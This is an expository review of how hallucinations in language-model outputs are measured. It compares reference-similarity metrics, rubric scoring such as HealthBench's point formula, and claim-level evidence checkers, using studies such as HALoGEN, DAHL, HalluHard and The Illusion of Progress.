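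This was a hard test for the similarity formulas. The study used the source as the "reference", so the baseline apparently compared short outputs with much longer documents, and even a faithful summary of a long conversation will always have low recall. The rubric did not clearly outperform every other method, since a small model that Jing and colleagues had trained on planted errors was off by only 0.51 points.

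All the judges had trouble with the property descriptions. Claude 3 Haiku's instructions encouraged expressive adjectives, but the rubric treated adjectives with no basis in the source as inaccurate. A judge that followed the rubric would therefore penalize the model for following its instructions. Jing and colleagues recommend adapting the rubric to each use, but scores from different versions would then be hard to compare. GPT-4 also applied a criterion that was not in the rubric, giving the lowest score to 6.8% of the faithful sentences, mainly because each left out much of the conversation.

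The labels in this study were synthetic, and some of the expected scores are debatable. The altered sentence that compares a booking charge with the price of an iPhone still gives the right charge, so the rubric's description of a score of 1 hardly fits it. Jing and colleagues reply that developers rarely have enough real hallucinations to test with, and that some of the planted ones were subtle. GPT-4 consistently missed one in which "will be dropped" was changed to "will not be dropped" in a sentence about a pending card charge. The judge models are also several generations old, so their scores are weak evidence of how well a current model would apply the rubric.

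### HealthBench's point system

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, has 5,000 health conversations, each with its own rubric. Physicians wrote the criteria, 48,562 in total, and gave each one between −10 and +10 points. The judge decides only whether the answer meets each criterion. Negative points are for things that an answer should not do, so "meeting" a negative criterion is bad. Akyürek and colleagues, who use the same system, give the formula for one answer as

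$$s = \frac{\sum_i w_i I_i}{\sum_{i:\,w_i>0} w_i}$$

Here $w_i$ is the number of points for criterion $i$, and $I_i$ is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 otherwise. The denominator includes only the positive points, so a perfect answer scores 1. The next table applies the formula to the three outputs about drug A, using an invented rubric.

| Criterion | Points | Output 1: paraphrase | Output 2: wrong number | Output 3: addition |
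|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says that systolic blood pressure fell by 8 mmHg | +10 | +10 | 0 | +10 |
| Says that the trial had 240 adults | +5 | +5 | +5 | +5 |
| Invents a treatment recommendation | −8 | 0 | 0 | −8 |
| Total | 15 available | 15 | 5 | 7 |
| Score | | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.47 |

ROUGE-1 gave these outputs 0.67, 0.92 and 0.80, so the faithful paraphrase moves from last place to first under the rubric. But this result depends on the rubric's author anticipating the errors. Without the penalty for an invented recommendation, output 3 would also score 1.00.

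The formula can also give an error and an omission the same score. An output that gave the sample size but did not mention blood pressure would contain no hallucination, yet it would score 0.33, the same as output 2. One solution is to subtract 10 points for stating the wrong reduction in blood pressure, which would lower output 2's score to −0.33. *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care* (2026) uses another solution for three of its five aspects. A criterion earns full points if the answer meets it, half for a partial answer, nothing for an omission and minus half for an error. If the two facts about drug A were worth 50 points each, output 2 would get 25 out of 100 and the output with the omission would get 50.

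Under HealthBench's official rule, a single answer can have a negative score. Only the average over all conversations has a minimum of 0, as *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) explains. Ravichandran and colleagues publish code that raises each negative score to 0. One of their examples is a question about a haemophilia patient who is still bleeding. The answer earns 7 points for mentioning fluids but loses 10 for not telling the user to call for emergency help. It also misses the 10 points available for advising an immediate call and the 8 for giving a specific dose of clotting factor. Its total is −3 out of a possible 25, which gives a score of −0.12 under the official rule and 0 under Ravichandran and colleagues' code.

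This difference can change a model's average a lot. If two answers score −0.5 and 0.5, the official average is 0, but raising the negative score to 0 first makes it 0.25. *Beyond Fluency* (2026), a benchmark for Saudi dialect and culture, also allows negative scores, on the grounds that a wrong answer with fabrications is misleading, not just unhelpful. That is a good reason to keep negative scores when measuring hallucination.

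The wording of a criterion also affects the score. Suppose the rubric's author replaced the −8 for inventing a recommendation with +8 for not inventing one. The paraphrase would still score 1.00, but output 2 would rise from 0.33 to 0.57 and output 3 from 0.47 to 0.65. Akyürek and colleagues propose a normalized score that avoids this problem by subtracting the lowest possible total from both the numerator and the denominator. With it, output 2 scores 0.57 and output 3 scores 0.65 under either version of the rubric. They use the normalized score to compare categories of criteria but keep HealthBench's formula for their main results.

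Longer answers have more chances to meet positive criteria. According to *InclusionMed* (2026), the later HealthBench Professional adjusts each grade for response length before averaging.

### Why advocates prefer rubrics

The strongest argument for rubrics is that most questions have no single right answer. One of Akyürek and colleagues' questions is about how a bank should keep enough cash available during a market shock. An answer earns 7 points on one criterion if it includes at least two of six ways to change the timing of payments, in any order and wording. A reference text would have to include some of the six and leave out others, and a similarity metric would then penalize answers that chose differently.

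Advocates also argue that a rubric shows what went wrong. Dhole and Agichtein (2026) point out in *RubricRAG* that a single number rarely explains why an answer is bad or how to improve the system that produced it. In the table above, output 2 loses its points on the blood-pressure result and output 3 on the recommendation, and a developer might fix these two errors in different ways. The ROUGE scores of 0.92 and 0.80 don't show where either output went wrong.

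*EXPERTLONGBENCH* (Ruan, Nair and colleagues, 2025) provides a larger example, testing eleven models on professional tasks such as summarizing legal cases and describing molecules. The models produced some content for over 67% of the items that experts had listed, but the best model's average F1 score for correctness was only 26.8%. Many outputs therefore looked fairly complete while much of their content was wrong, which an overall quality rating could easily have hidden. This argument depends on the judge not letting a good impression of one aspect raise the score for another.

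Third, experts can write their knowledge into the criteria. Dhole and Agichtein reproduce a HealthBench rubric for a woman in labour at a rural health post with no surgical unit. If the umbilical cord comes out before the baby, an answer gains 7 points for telling her to raise her hips and not push the cord back in. If the baby's shoulders are stuck, an answer loses 10 points for suggesting pulling hard on its head. A judge doesn't need to know obstetrics to apply these criteria. Experts can also add rules that reflect the purpose of a text. For example, Ruan and colleagues' legal rubric requires a case summary to identify the cause of action, its legal basis and the remedy sought.

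### Generic and question-specific rubrics

These benefits are greatest when each question has its own rubric. A generic criterion such as "the answer is accurate" leaves the judge to find the errors, while a specific one names the fact to look for. Dhole and Agichtein tested whether Qwen models of several sizes would prefer a physician's answer to a bad one when given no rubric, five generic criteria, 37 criteria shared among many questions, or the criteria for the particular question. The question-specific criteria worked best. The generic criteria produced many ties because the judges often decided that both answers met them.

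The test probably favoured the specific rubrics. Dhole and Agichtein created the bad answers by having a model follow criteria from unrelated questions, so those answers were likely to miss points required by the original question's rubric. A hallucinated answer, by contrast, is usually on topic and may contain nearly all the right facts. The result is good evidence that specific rubrics detect missing content, but weaker evidence that they detect false content.

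Specific rubrics also take a lot of expert labor. Akyürek and colleagues needed 182 professionals to write 1,100 tasks and 19,356 criteria, and a separate group of experts then reviewed the criteria and accepted 93.9% of them. Having a model write the rubrics would reduce this labor, but the results are mixed. Dhole and Agichtein scored answers with rubrics written by Qwen3-14B and with rubrics written by physicians. The two sets of scores had a rank correlation of 0.43 when the model wrote its rubrics without examples, and 0.55 when it was shown rubrics for similar questions.

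Ruan and colleagues use one rubric for each type of task and combine it with reference texts. Experts spent over ten hours writing the rubric for legal case summaries, but it applies to all 100 cases in the dataset. A model extracts the information for each item, such as the remedy sought, from both the output and a human-written reference, and a judge then compares the two. Differences in wording and order matter much less than with ROUGE, and the experts don't have to write out the right answer for every case. The method still depends on a good reference text.

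Combining generic and specific criteria makes sense for scoring hallucination. A rubric author can list the facts that a good answer about drug A must contain, but can't list every possible false addition. A generic criterion against unsupported additions covers more of them, if the judge can see the source.

### Five-point scales and yes/no items

The main reason to use a scale is that errors differ in severity. *PersistBench* (2026), which tests how models use their stored memories of a user, scores two kinds of harmful behaviour on a five-point scale. Three judges were tested with several scales and agreed most often when using the five-point one. The benchmark uses a three-point scale for helpful uses of memory, where the only outcomes of interest were failure, partial success and success.

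Scales longer than about five points seem to add little. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) found that five-point scales were modestly more reliable than three-point ones, but that seven-point scales were not consistently better than five-point ones. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, had twelve graduate students and six models rate 150 items on three scales. The intraclass correlation between the average human and model scores was 0.853 on the 0–5 scale, 0.805 on 0–10 and 0.840 on 0–100.

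These differences are small, and raters could use fractions on all three scales, so there is no obvious reason why 0–10 did worst. The type of task mattered far more. On the 0–5 scale, the correlation was 0.905 for judging whether two sentences had similar meanings, but only 0.582 for summaries and 0.565 for TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answers. The last two tasks are closer to hallucination scoring, so changing the scale is unlikely to solve the main problem.

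Yes/no items leave the judge less to interpret, because it decides only whether an answer meets a criterion, not how well. *ResearchRubrics* (2025), a benchmark for AI research assistants, compared yes/no grading with a three-level system that allowed partial credit. Agreement between judges and people, measured by macro F1 (the average of the F1 scores for each label), was 0.72 to 0.76 for yes/no grading and 0.53 to 0.57 for three levels.

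Much of the gap of about 20 points could come from having an extra label. If the labels were equally common, random guessing would score about 0.50 with two labels and 0.33 with three. Yes/no grading would probably still score slightly higher after accounting for this difference.

Huynh and colleagues got the opposite result when they tested how well judges could tell whether a model had followed instructions. GPT-4o's rank correlation with experts was 0.536 when it gave a single score from 1 to 5 and 0.464 when it answered yes/no questions one at a time. When it answered all the questions in one request, it said yes too often and the correlation fell to 0.167. Huynh and colleagues suggest that the proportion of yes answers is a poor summary because some questions matter more than others. Splitting a judgment into small items can also make it harder to notice what is missing from the whole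 answer. Chen and colleagues report that Zhang (2026) found this on tasks where completeness mattered.

HealthBench's points deal with part of this problem. The judge still answers yes or no, but the rubric's author decides in advance how serious each failure is. This works well when the severity is predictable, as with failing to call for emergency help, but less well for "gives a wrong dose", which could mean a harmless rounding error or a fatal overdose. The author can write separate items for small and large errors, or use a scale and let the judge rate the severity.

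## The case for checking each claim against evidence

Under the hypothetical rubric for drug A, output 3 lost points only because the rubric's author had thought to penalize a fabricated treatment recommendation. In claim-level checking, the checker looks for evidence for every claim in the output, including the one about first-line treatment, whether or not anyone expected it.

A generic criterion against unsupported additions also covers errors that nobody predicted, but the judge has to find them while reading the whole text. Claim-level checking requires a separate verdict on each claim. The reasoning is that hallucination is a property of single claims, so a score should count claims instead of rating the whole text. Seo, Lim and colleagues (2024) point out in *DAHL* that a sentence can contain both true and false information. Rating such a sentence as one unit makes the text look less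 accurate than it is.

### From text to score

Most versions of the method have the same five steps:

1. A language model splits the text into claims, each of which is either true or false.
2. The model drops anything that nobody could check, such as an opinion.
3. A program looks for evidence in the source, an encyclopaedia or web pages.
4. A second model, or the same one with a new prompt, decides whether the evidence supports each claim.
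5. The score is the share of claims that the evidence does not support. Some versions report the supported share instead.

The table applies these steps to the outputs about drug A, with the source as the evidence.

| Claim | Output 1: paraphrase | Output 2: wrong number | Output 3: addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A lowered systolic blood pressure | Supported | Supported | Supported |
| It fell by 8 mmHg (18 in output 2) | Supported | Unsupported | Supported |
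| 240 adults took the drug | Supported | Supported | Supported |
| Drug A is now first-line treatment | | | Unsupported |
| Unsupported share | 0/3 | 1/3 | 1/4 |

The paraphrase gets a perfect score although its wording differs from the source. The score for output 3 depends on which evidence the checker has. It would be 0/4 if the checker also had a clinical guideline recommending drug A as first-line treatment.

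The score also depends on how finely the model splits the text. If the model treats the fall in blood pressure and its size as one claim, output 2 scores 1/2 and output 3 scores 1/3. If it treats "240 people took the drug" and "they were adults" as separate claims, the scores are 1/4 and 1/5. If it doesn't split the text, each output is a single unsupported claim and scores 1/1.

People and models split texts differently. In an example from Seo and colleagues, annotators split "The patient is completely unconscious and immobile" into two claims, while GPT-4o kept it as one. If the patient were unconscious but could move, the sentence would be half wrong when scored as two claims and entirely wrong when scored as one. Using the same splitter for every model makes the scores more comparable, but it could still split one model's long lists differently from another's short sentences.

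### FActScore, SAFE and VeriScore

FActScore popularized this method in 2023. It splits biographies into short facts and checks them against Wikipedia, which works well for people who have a detailed Wikipedia article.

SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator, followed in 2024 and uses Google instead. For each claim, a model writes up to five search queries, reading the results of each before writing the next. It then decides whether the results support the claim. In *HalluHard*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) criticize SAFE for reading only the short snippets on the results page. The evidence for a technical claim may be in a table or footnote that no snippet shows, and an ambiguous snippet can appear to confirm a false claim.

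VeriScore, also from 2024, focuses on the second step. Nearly every sentence in a biography states a fact, but answers to everyday questions also contain advice, opinions and hypothetical examples. VeriScore extracts only the claims that evidence could verify, so the rest of the answer does not affect the score.

### HALoGEN's score and refusals

Ravichander and colleagues use a different splitter and checker for each of HALoGEN's nine tasks. For computer code, a program extracts the name of every imported package and looks it up in the Python package index. For summaries, GPT-3.5 lists the facts and decides whether the article supports each one. For biographies, they use FActScore. They define the hallucination score as

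$$f(y) = \frac{1}{|P_y|}\sum_{p \in P_y}\mathbf{1}[p \text{ is unsupported}], \qquad H = \mathbb{E}\left[f(y) \mid R(y)=1\right]$$

Here $P_y$ is the set of claims in answer $y$, and $R(y)$ is 1 if the model answered and 0 if it refused. As in the table above, $f(y)$ is the share of those claims that are unsupported, and $H$ is the average of $f(y)$ over the answers that were not refusals. If outputs 2 and 3 were a model's only answers, $H$ would be (1/3 + 1/4) / 2, or 0.29, and adding refusals would not change it.

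Ravichander and colleagues report a separate response ratio, which is the share of prompts that a model answered. They also calculate a utility score, which gives a refusal 0 when the model should have answered and 1 when it should have refused. In the biography task, Llama 2 70B had a hallucination score of 0.34 and the 13B version had 0.51. But the 70B model answered only 65% of the prompts while the 13B model answered nearly all of them, so the 13B model had the higher utility, 0.49 against 0.43.

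The hallucination score can be very misleading without the response ratio. One task asks about meetings between historical figures who could not have met, such as Friedrich Nietzsche and James Watt, who died before Nietzsche was born. GPT-4 correctly refused almost every time, and its utility rounded to 1.0. But its hallucination score was also 1.0, the worst possible, because it averaged only the few answers in which GPT-4 did not refuse.

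Labelling individual claims lets researchers study the errors. Ravichander and colleagues examined 100 hallucinated claims in summaries from the better models and found that 83% were intrinsic. Most hallucinations in the older summaries that Maynez and colleagues studied were extrinsic.

### DAHL

DAHL applies the method to biomedicine. Seo and colleagues had GPT-4 write exam questions based on 2,519 research papers, and kept 8,573 that made sense without the paper. GPT-4o splits each answer into claims, and a Llama 3 model with access to online documents labels each one true or false. The DAHL score is the average share of claims labeled true. GPT-4o scored 0.94, and the open models ranged from 0.74 to 0.90.

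Like HALoGEN, DAHL leaves out non-committal answers. It also leaves out any answer containing a claim that the checker labels "unknown". This rule could hide some of the worst hallucinations, because there may be nothing online about an invented detail.

Checking claims one at a time also removes their context. A model was asked how often cystic lymphangioma, a benign growth, occurs in newborns. It replied that "the authors" had reviewed the birth records of a single hospital. A checker given only this claim can't identify the authors. Seo and colleagues found that their checker tended to label claims with unclear pronouns false or unknown, while people used the surrounding sentences to interpret them.

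Two annotators split 99 of the answers into claims and checked each claim. Their scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.55 with the automatic ones, so the automatic scores account for only about 30% of the variation in the human scores. Seo and colleagues report that GPT-4o and an annotator did not differ significantly in the number of claims they found. This is weak evidence that GPT-4o splits answers well, because two splitters can produce the same number of claims with different content.

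### HalluHard and cited sources

HalluHard, a benchmark by Fan and colleagues, requires models to cite a source for each factual claim, so the checker has a place to look. It has 950 opening questions, with 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on coding. Another model asks two follow-up questions in each conversation.

Outside coding, the checker extracts claims that come with a citation. GPT-5 mini then searches the web in up to five rounds, stopping when it has enough evidence. Unlike SAFE, it can open web pages and PDFs, and it works from the most relevant passages, up to about 1,500 words. It checks whether the cited work exists as described and fully supports the claim. If either check fails, the claim counts as a hallucination.

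This is a stricter test than asking whether a claim is true. A correct statement fails if it cites the wrong paper or if the cited paper only partly supports it. But a false statement without a citation is not checked, although the models' instructions should make such statements less common.

For coding, Fan and colleagues had the judge assess the whole answer instead of checking each claim separately. If the model defines a function in its answer and uses it later, a web search would not find that function and would wrongly label it as invented. The judge marks an answer as hallucinated if it contains even one invented package, installation command or function.

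The table gives the hallucination rates, in per cent, for two of the best models tested.

| Field | GPT-5.2 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Thinking with web search | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 with web search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 33.5 | 35.6 | 44.8 | 33.0 |
| Research papers | 75.3 | 52.6 | 84.0 | 29.6 |
| Medical guidelines | 74.0 | 48.8 | 85.6 | 29.2 |
| Coding | 32.2 | 15.8 | 25.7 | 29.0 |
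| Average | 53.8 | 38.2 | 60.0 | 30.2 |

These models date from late 2025, so current ones may do better. The averages are also hard to interpret because they combine the share of hallucinated claims in three fields with the share of hallucinated answers in coding.

Web search reduced Opus 4.5's rate of wrong or nonexistent references on research papers from 38.6% to 7.0%, but 29.5% of its claims still lacked support from the cited source. The judge automatically counts a claim with a bad reference as unsupported, so for about 22% of the claims, Opus cited a real paper that did not fully support what it wrote. HALoGEN would miss these errors because it checks only whether a cited title exists.

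Hallucination rates rose in later turns in the three fields with citations. Fan and colleagues attribute this partly to models repeating their own mistakes. In the research conversations, between 4% and 20% of the wrong references from the first turn reappeared, depending on the model.

### Errors in checking

In Fan and colleagues' test, extracting claims was easier than deciding whether the evidence supported them. Two postgraduate students extracted claims from ten research answers by hand, and the automatic extractor found all 120 claims that both students had found. It also produced eight others, seven of which were valid. The table shows how often various checkers agreed with people on whether the evidence supported a claim.

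| Checker | What it checked | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| HALoGEN | Facts in summaries | 91% |
| HALoGEN | Facts in simplified texts | 92% |
| HALoGEN | Refusals to describe impossible meetings | 83% |
| SAFE | Support from cited research papers | 81.8% |
| OpenAI model with web search | Support from cited research papers | 84.9% |
| HalluHard's judge | Support from cited research papers | 87.9% |
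| HalluHard's judge | Support from cited legal authorities | 86% |

The two students agreed with each other on 92.5% of the research claims. HalluHard's judge came closest to this rate, but its lead over SAFE was only about seven claims. It costs about a third as much as OpenAI's web search. The agreement rates are raw, so some of the agreement is due to chance.

An error rate of 9% matters most when hallucinations are rare. HALoGEN found that 3% of the facts in GPT-4's summaries were unsupported. If its checker was also wrong about 9% of those facts, at least two-thirds of its mistakes must have been missed hallucinations, and the true rate would be between 6% and 12%. The checker may have been more accurate on GPT-4's summaries than on those of weaker models, but a difference of one or two points between good models would still mean very little.

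Some errors come from failed searches. SAFE rejected a correct claim about leptoquarks, a type of hypothetical particle, because the search snippets did not include the details, while HalluHard's judge found them in the full text. But the same judge rejected a genuine court case because it could not confirm the volume and page numbers online. A true claim counts against a model if the checker can't find the evidence, which is most likely for obscure topics.

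Even an exact search can mistake a real package for an invented one. HALoGEN's list of invented Python packages includes "rest_framework", the name programmers use to import a real package that the package index lists as "djangorestframework".

### Omissions and severity

An output containing only the claim that 240 adults took drug A would score 0/1, a perfect result, despite leaving out the effect on blood pressure. As with CHARM, the error rate for descriptions of molecules, a model can improve its score by including less information. Adding safe claims also improves the score. If output 2 also mentioned the 12 weeks, its score would improve from 1/3 to 1/4, even though the wrong number would remain.

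Ravichander and colleagues acknowledge that their scores do not measure whether an answer contains everything it should. For this reason, many claim-level benchmarks also report recall. Fan and colleagues instead check five randomly chosen claims from each answer, which they say reduces the problem. Sampling this way gives long and short answers similar weight, but a random sample has the same expected share of hallucinations as the full set, so a model that made only safe claims would still score well.

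The score also treats all errors as equally serious. HalluHard's judge rejected a reference to a physics article because the page range ended at 644 instead of 645. That counts as one hallucination, as would an invented court ruling or a wrong dose. An evaluator could give some claims more weight, but would then have to decide how serious each type of error is, as the author of a rubric does when assigning points.

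## Does similarity to a reference text track hallucination?

As the example about drug A showed, a similarity metric can score a faithful paraphrase too low and a wrong answer with similar wording too high. Studies from 2025 and 2026 found many cases of both. The main problem was false alarms for short answers to factual questions and missed errors for longer medical conclusions.

### 200 answers labeled by people

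A hallucination detector estimates whether an answer is hallucinated without seeing a reference answer. To test one, developers need to know which answers are wrong. Many of them label an answer as hallucinated if its ROUGE-L score against a reference answer is below 0.3. In *The Illusion of Progress*, Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues (2025) tested whether these labels are right.

They used about 11,600 questions from NQ-Open (real Google queries), TriviaQA, and SQuAD (a reading comprehension test, used here without its passages). They instructed two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, to answer as briefly as possible.

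The alternative to ROUGE was a judge, GPT-4o mini, which labeled each answer correct, incorrect or a refusal. The judge also received the reference answer, so the study tests the ROUGE formula and not the use of reference texts in general. It also provides little evidence about rubrics with several aspects, since the judge gave each answer only one label.

Three people then labeled 200 of Mistral's answers to NQ-Open questions, with a kappa of 0.799 between them. The table shows how the two methods compared with the human labels.

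| Method | Precision | Recall | Agreement | Hallucinations caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 0.736 | 0.957 | 0.723 | 67 of 70 | 24 |
| ROUGE | 0.401 | 0.957 | 0.142 | 67 of 70 | 100 |

The counts in the last two columns are not in the paper, but they reproduce all of its figures if "agreement" means Cohen's kappa. ROUGE caught almost every hallucination because it flagged 167 of the 200 answers. Flagging all 200 would have given a precision of 0.35, so ROUGE's precision of 0.401 is barely an improvement. One passage in the paper describes ROUGE as having "high precision" and missing many critical errors, but the results show the opposite.

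These error rates are not typical, because Janiak and colleagues deliberately included many answers on which ROUGE and the judge disagreed (the counts imply between 76 and 130). Disagreement was also common in the full dataset. When Mistral answered the NQ-Open questions without seeing example answers, the judge labeled 39.0% of its answers correct and ROUGE only 7.8%, so the two disagreed on at least 31%.

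### Correct answers with different wording

Most of ROUGE's false alarms seem to come from correct answers that are longer than the reference. In one of the paper's examples, the question is when *Pride and Prejudice* was written, and the reference answer is "1813". The model gives this date in a 12-word sentence that also names Jane Austen. Only the date matches the reference, so the ROUGE-L score is 0.15. If the reference is a single word, any answer longer than five words scores below 0.3, even if it contains that word. Janiak and colleagues report that such false alarms were ROUGE's most frequent type of error, and that answers of over 100 tokens (words or parts of words) consistently fell below the threshold whether or not they were correct.

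The choice of threshold accounts for part of this. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (2025) found that how well ROUGE-L and BERTScore agreed with human labels depended heavily on the threshold chosen. AUROC avoids this problem because it uses only the order of the scores. Here it compares every correct answer with every hallucinated one, instead of using matched pairs. The next table shows how well several metrics separated the answers the judge labeled correct from the rest, averaged over the three datasets. SummaC and UniEval are models trained to check factual consistency. In the last two columns, the prompt included five example questions with short answers.

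| Metric | Llama | Mistral | Llama, with examples | Mistral, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE | 0.878 | 0.825 | 0.921 | 0.878 |
| BERTScore | 0.769 | 0.730 | 0.848 | 0.770 |
| BLEU | 0.624 | 0.682 | 0.536 | 0.627 |
| SummaC | 0.782 | 0.778 | 0.776 | 0.795 |
| UniEval | 0.830 | 0.706 | 0.933 | 0.801 |

ROUGE looks much better here than in the human study, and it beat BERTScore in every column, even though BERTScore's embeddings are supposed to handle differences in wording. But GPT-4o mini, not people, produced these labels, so the table shows only how closely each metric agrees with that model. A lower threshold would probably remove many of ROUGE's false alarms, but the best threshold depends on the lengths of the answers and references, so researchers would need some human labels to find it.

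### Changes in the ranking of detectors

Janiak and colleagues then tested six detectors against both sets of labels. Perplexity measures how improbable an answer's words were under the model that wrote it. Semantic entropy measures how much the meaning varies across ten answers to the same question, and length-normalized entropy measures the model's uncertainty over those ten answers, adjusted for their length. Eigenscore, eRank and LogDet use the model's internal representations. The table gives AUROCs on Mistral's answers to NQ-Open questions, with no examples in the prompt, for the six detectors and for a baseline that treats longer answers as more likely to be hallucinated.

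| Detector | ROUGE's labels | Judge's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Answer length | 0.934 | 0.634 |
| eRank | 0.925 | 0.678 |
| Eigenscore | 0.873 | 0.669 |
| Perplexity | 0.852 | 0.584 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.836 | 0.729 |
| Length-normalized entropy | 0.718 | 0.645 |
| LogDet | 0.628 | 0.508 |

When the judge's labels replace ROUGE's, semantic entropy moves from fifth place to first and answer length drops from first to fifth. Length ranks first with ROUGE's labels because ROUGE labels most long answers as hallucinated, so any detector whose scores rise with length seems to predict hallucination. For Mistral, Eigenscore had a correlation of 0.894 with answer length, and eRank had a correlation of 0.803.

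The paper's headline figure, a drop of up to 45.9%, is the fall in perplexity's AUROC from 0.852 to 0.584. Janiak and colleagues calculated this percentage by dividing the difference by the lower figure; dividing by the starting value gives 31%. Neither percentage is very informative, because random guessing would still give an AUROC of 0.5. Perplexity's lead over random guessing shrank from 0.352 to 0.084, a loss of about three-quarters.

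The scores changed much less for Llama. Averaged over the three datasets, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.751 with ROUGE's labels and 0.760 with the judge's, and perplexity also did slightly better with the judge's. The paper's conclusion that performance drops steeply "across all methods" is therefore too strong. But the ranking also changed for Llama. eRank, which the team had adapted for this purpose, was the best of the six methods with ROUGE's labels and only fourth with the judge's. The team presents this as an example of how ROUGE can mislead people developing a new method.

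*Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025) found that BLEU and ROUGE also disagree substantially with each other, and that researchers could improve a detector's ranking by choosing a metric that favors it.

Another experiment shows how easily length can distort these tests. Janiak and colleagues repeated sentences in Mistral's answers, which lowered their ROUGE scores without adding content. For example, if the reference is "1813", the answer "In 1813" scores 0.67, but five copies of it in a row score 0.18. On NQ-Open, the detector's AUROC rose from 0.852 to 0.935 with one repetition and to 0.964 with four. It also rose from 0.842 to 0.948 on SQuAD and from 0.843 to 0.919 on TriviaQA. The detector appeared more accurate even though the facts in the answers had not changed. The paper does not name the detector, although 0.852 matches perplexity in the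 table above.

Length is somewhat related to hallucination. When prompts asked for brief answers, those the judge labeled wrong were on average more than twice as long as those it labeled correct. Asking for detailed answers instead reduced the share labeled correct from 69.7% to 60.4%. The paper explains this inconsistently, describing length as a contributing cause of hallucination in the main text but arguing in an appendix that it is not a direct cause. Among the detailed answers, correct and wrong ones had almost the same average length, so length would not have helped distinguish them.

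### Wrong answers with similar wording

ROUGE can also give a high score to an answer with the wrong meaning. For a question about the number of episodes in a season of *Grey's Anatomy*, the reference is "24 episodes" and the model's answer is "23 episodes", which scores 0.5 and passes the 0.3 threshold. Only three hallucinations in the sample of 200 passed, probably because most wrong answers to short questions share few words with the reference. In a longer text, changing a few words can reverse the meaning while leaving the rest of the text the same.

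*MedMeta* (Ha, Favre and Portet, 2026) tested BERTScore on this kind of text. Its benchmark contains 81 medical meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies. For each meta-analysis, seven models wrote a conclusion from the abstracts of the original studies, then wrote another from abstracts whose factual claims had been negated. The reference text in both cases was the meta-analysis's published conclusion. Three judges also compared each model's conclusion with the published one and used a rubric to score it from 0 to 5.

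| Model | BERTScore, original | BERTScore, negated | Judges, original | Judges, negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash 2.5 | 0.855 | 0.845 | 3.16 | 1.01 |
| O4 Mini | 0.835 | 0.840 | 2.79 | 1.19 |
| MedGemma 27B | 0.840 | 0.843 | 2.72 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 27B | 0.840 | 0.840 | 2.58 | 0.98 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.840 | 0.845 | 2.72 | 1.03 |
| Qwen3 8B (reasoning) | 0.840 | 0.845 | 2.56 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3 8B DeepSeek | 0.840 | 0.842 | 2.55 | 1.17 |

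For six of the seven models, the average BERTScore was the same or higher when the evidence was false. The differences were no larger than the standard errors of about 0.01. Rescaling would not put the scores in the right order.

This tested factuality more than faithfulness. Ha and colleagues report that the models accepted the negated claims and built them into coherent conclusions, so the conclusions were probably faithful to a false source. A useful metric should still have detected that they contradicted the reference text. The study's human annotators did not rate any of the negated conclusions, but the judges gave them low scores, as one would expect for conclusions that reverse the published findings.

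A list of guesses can also match the reference's words but get the meaning wrong. In *SC-Arena*, Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had models identify cell types from gene activity. They point out that the output "CD8 T cell, NK cell, B cell" can score well when the correct label is "T cell", although it names one type of T cell and two other kinds of immune cell. The output contains both words of the reference, so its ROUGE recall is 1. Two of its seven words match, so its F1 is only 0.44, but that would still pass the threshold of 0.3.

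### Results across datasets and models

*Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison. It covers six groups of metrics, four datasets, 37 models with 125 million to 70 billion parameters, and five decoding methods (procedures for choosing each word of an output). Its comparison of metrics with existing labels leaves out ROUGE and ordinary BERTScore but includes Knowledge-BERTScore. This metric tests the same kind of similarity as BERTScore, but it compares the output with the source instead of a reference text, which avoids the problems of a reference.

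The next table gives the weighted F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two labels, weighted by how common each label is. Begin consists of three sets of human-labeled chatbot replies, and HaluEval mixes correct responses with hallucinated ones that ChatGPT generated. Critic is a classifier trained on dialogue. Q² generates questions from the output and checks whether the source gives the same answers. The judge that the paper calls GPT-4 was GPT-4o mini.

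| Dataset | Judge | Critic | Knowledge-BERTScore | Q² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Begin CMU | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| Begin TC | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.51 |
| Begin WoW | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| HaluEval dialogue | 0.74 | 0.49 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| HaluEval questions | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| Average | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.57 |

The judge had the best average, but every other method beat or matched it on at least one dataset. Some of those wins are misleading. On Begin TC, Knowledge-BERTScore labeled 3,804 of the 3,805 replies as hallucinated. Because about 82% of them were hallucinated, it got a weighted F1 of 0.74, higher than the judge's 0.71. It also labeled nearly every reply as hallucinated on Begin WoW, but only about 61% were, and its score fell to 0.47.

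Knowledge-BERTScore did separate hallucinated answers from correct ones on the HaluEval questions, where it clearly beat the judge. Answer length may explain part of this result, because Janiak and colleagues found that the hallucinated answers in HaluEval tend to be longer than the correct ones.

Kulkarni and colleagues also tested whether the metrics' scores changed with a model's size, decoding method and instruction tuning on two datasets, TruthfulQA and FaithDial, a set of conversations based on given passages. The judge's scores and ROUGE-L's changed significantly with all three factors on both datasets. BERTScore did not change significantly with model size on TruthfulQA (p = 0.218), and BLEU did not change significantly with instruction tuning on FaithDial (p = 0.246).

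Most metrics gave better scores to decoding methods that favour the most probable words than to those that sample words at random, but BERTScore did not on FaithDial. These tests are weaker evidence than a comparison with human labels, because a metric can respond to a change in length or style, and larger models may not always hallucinate less.

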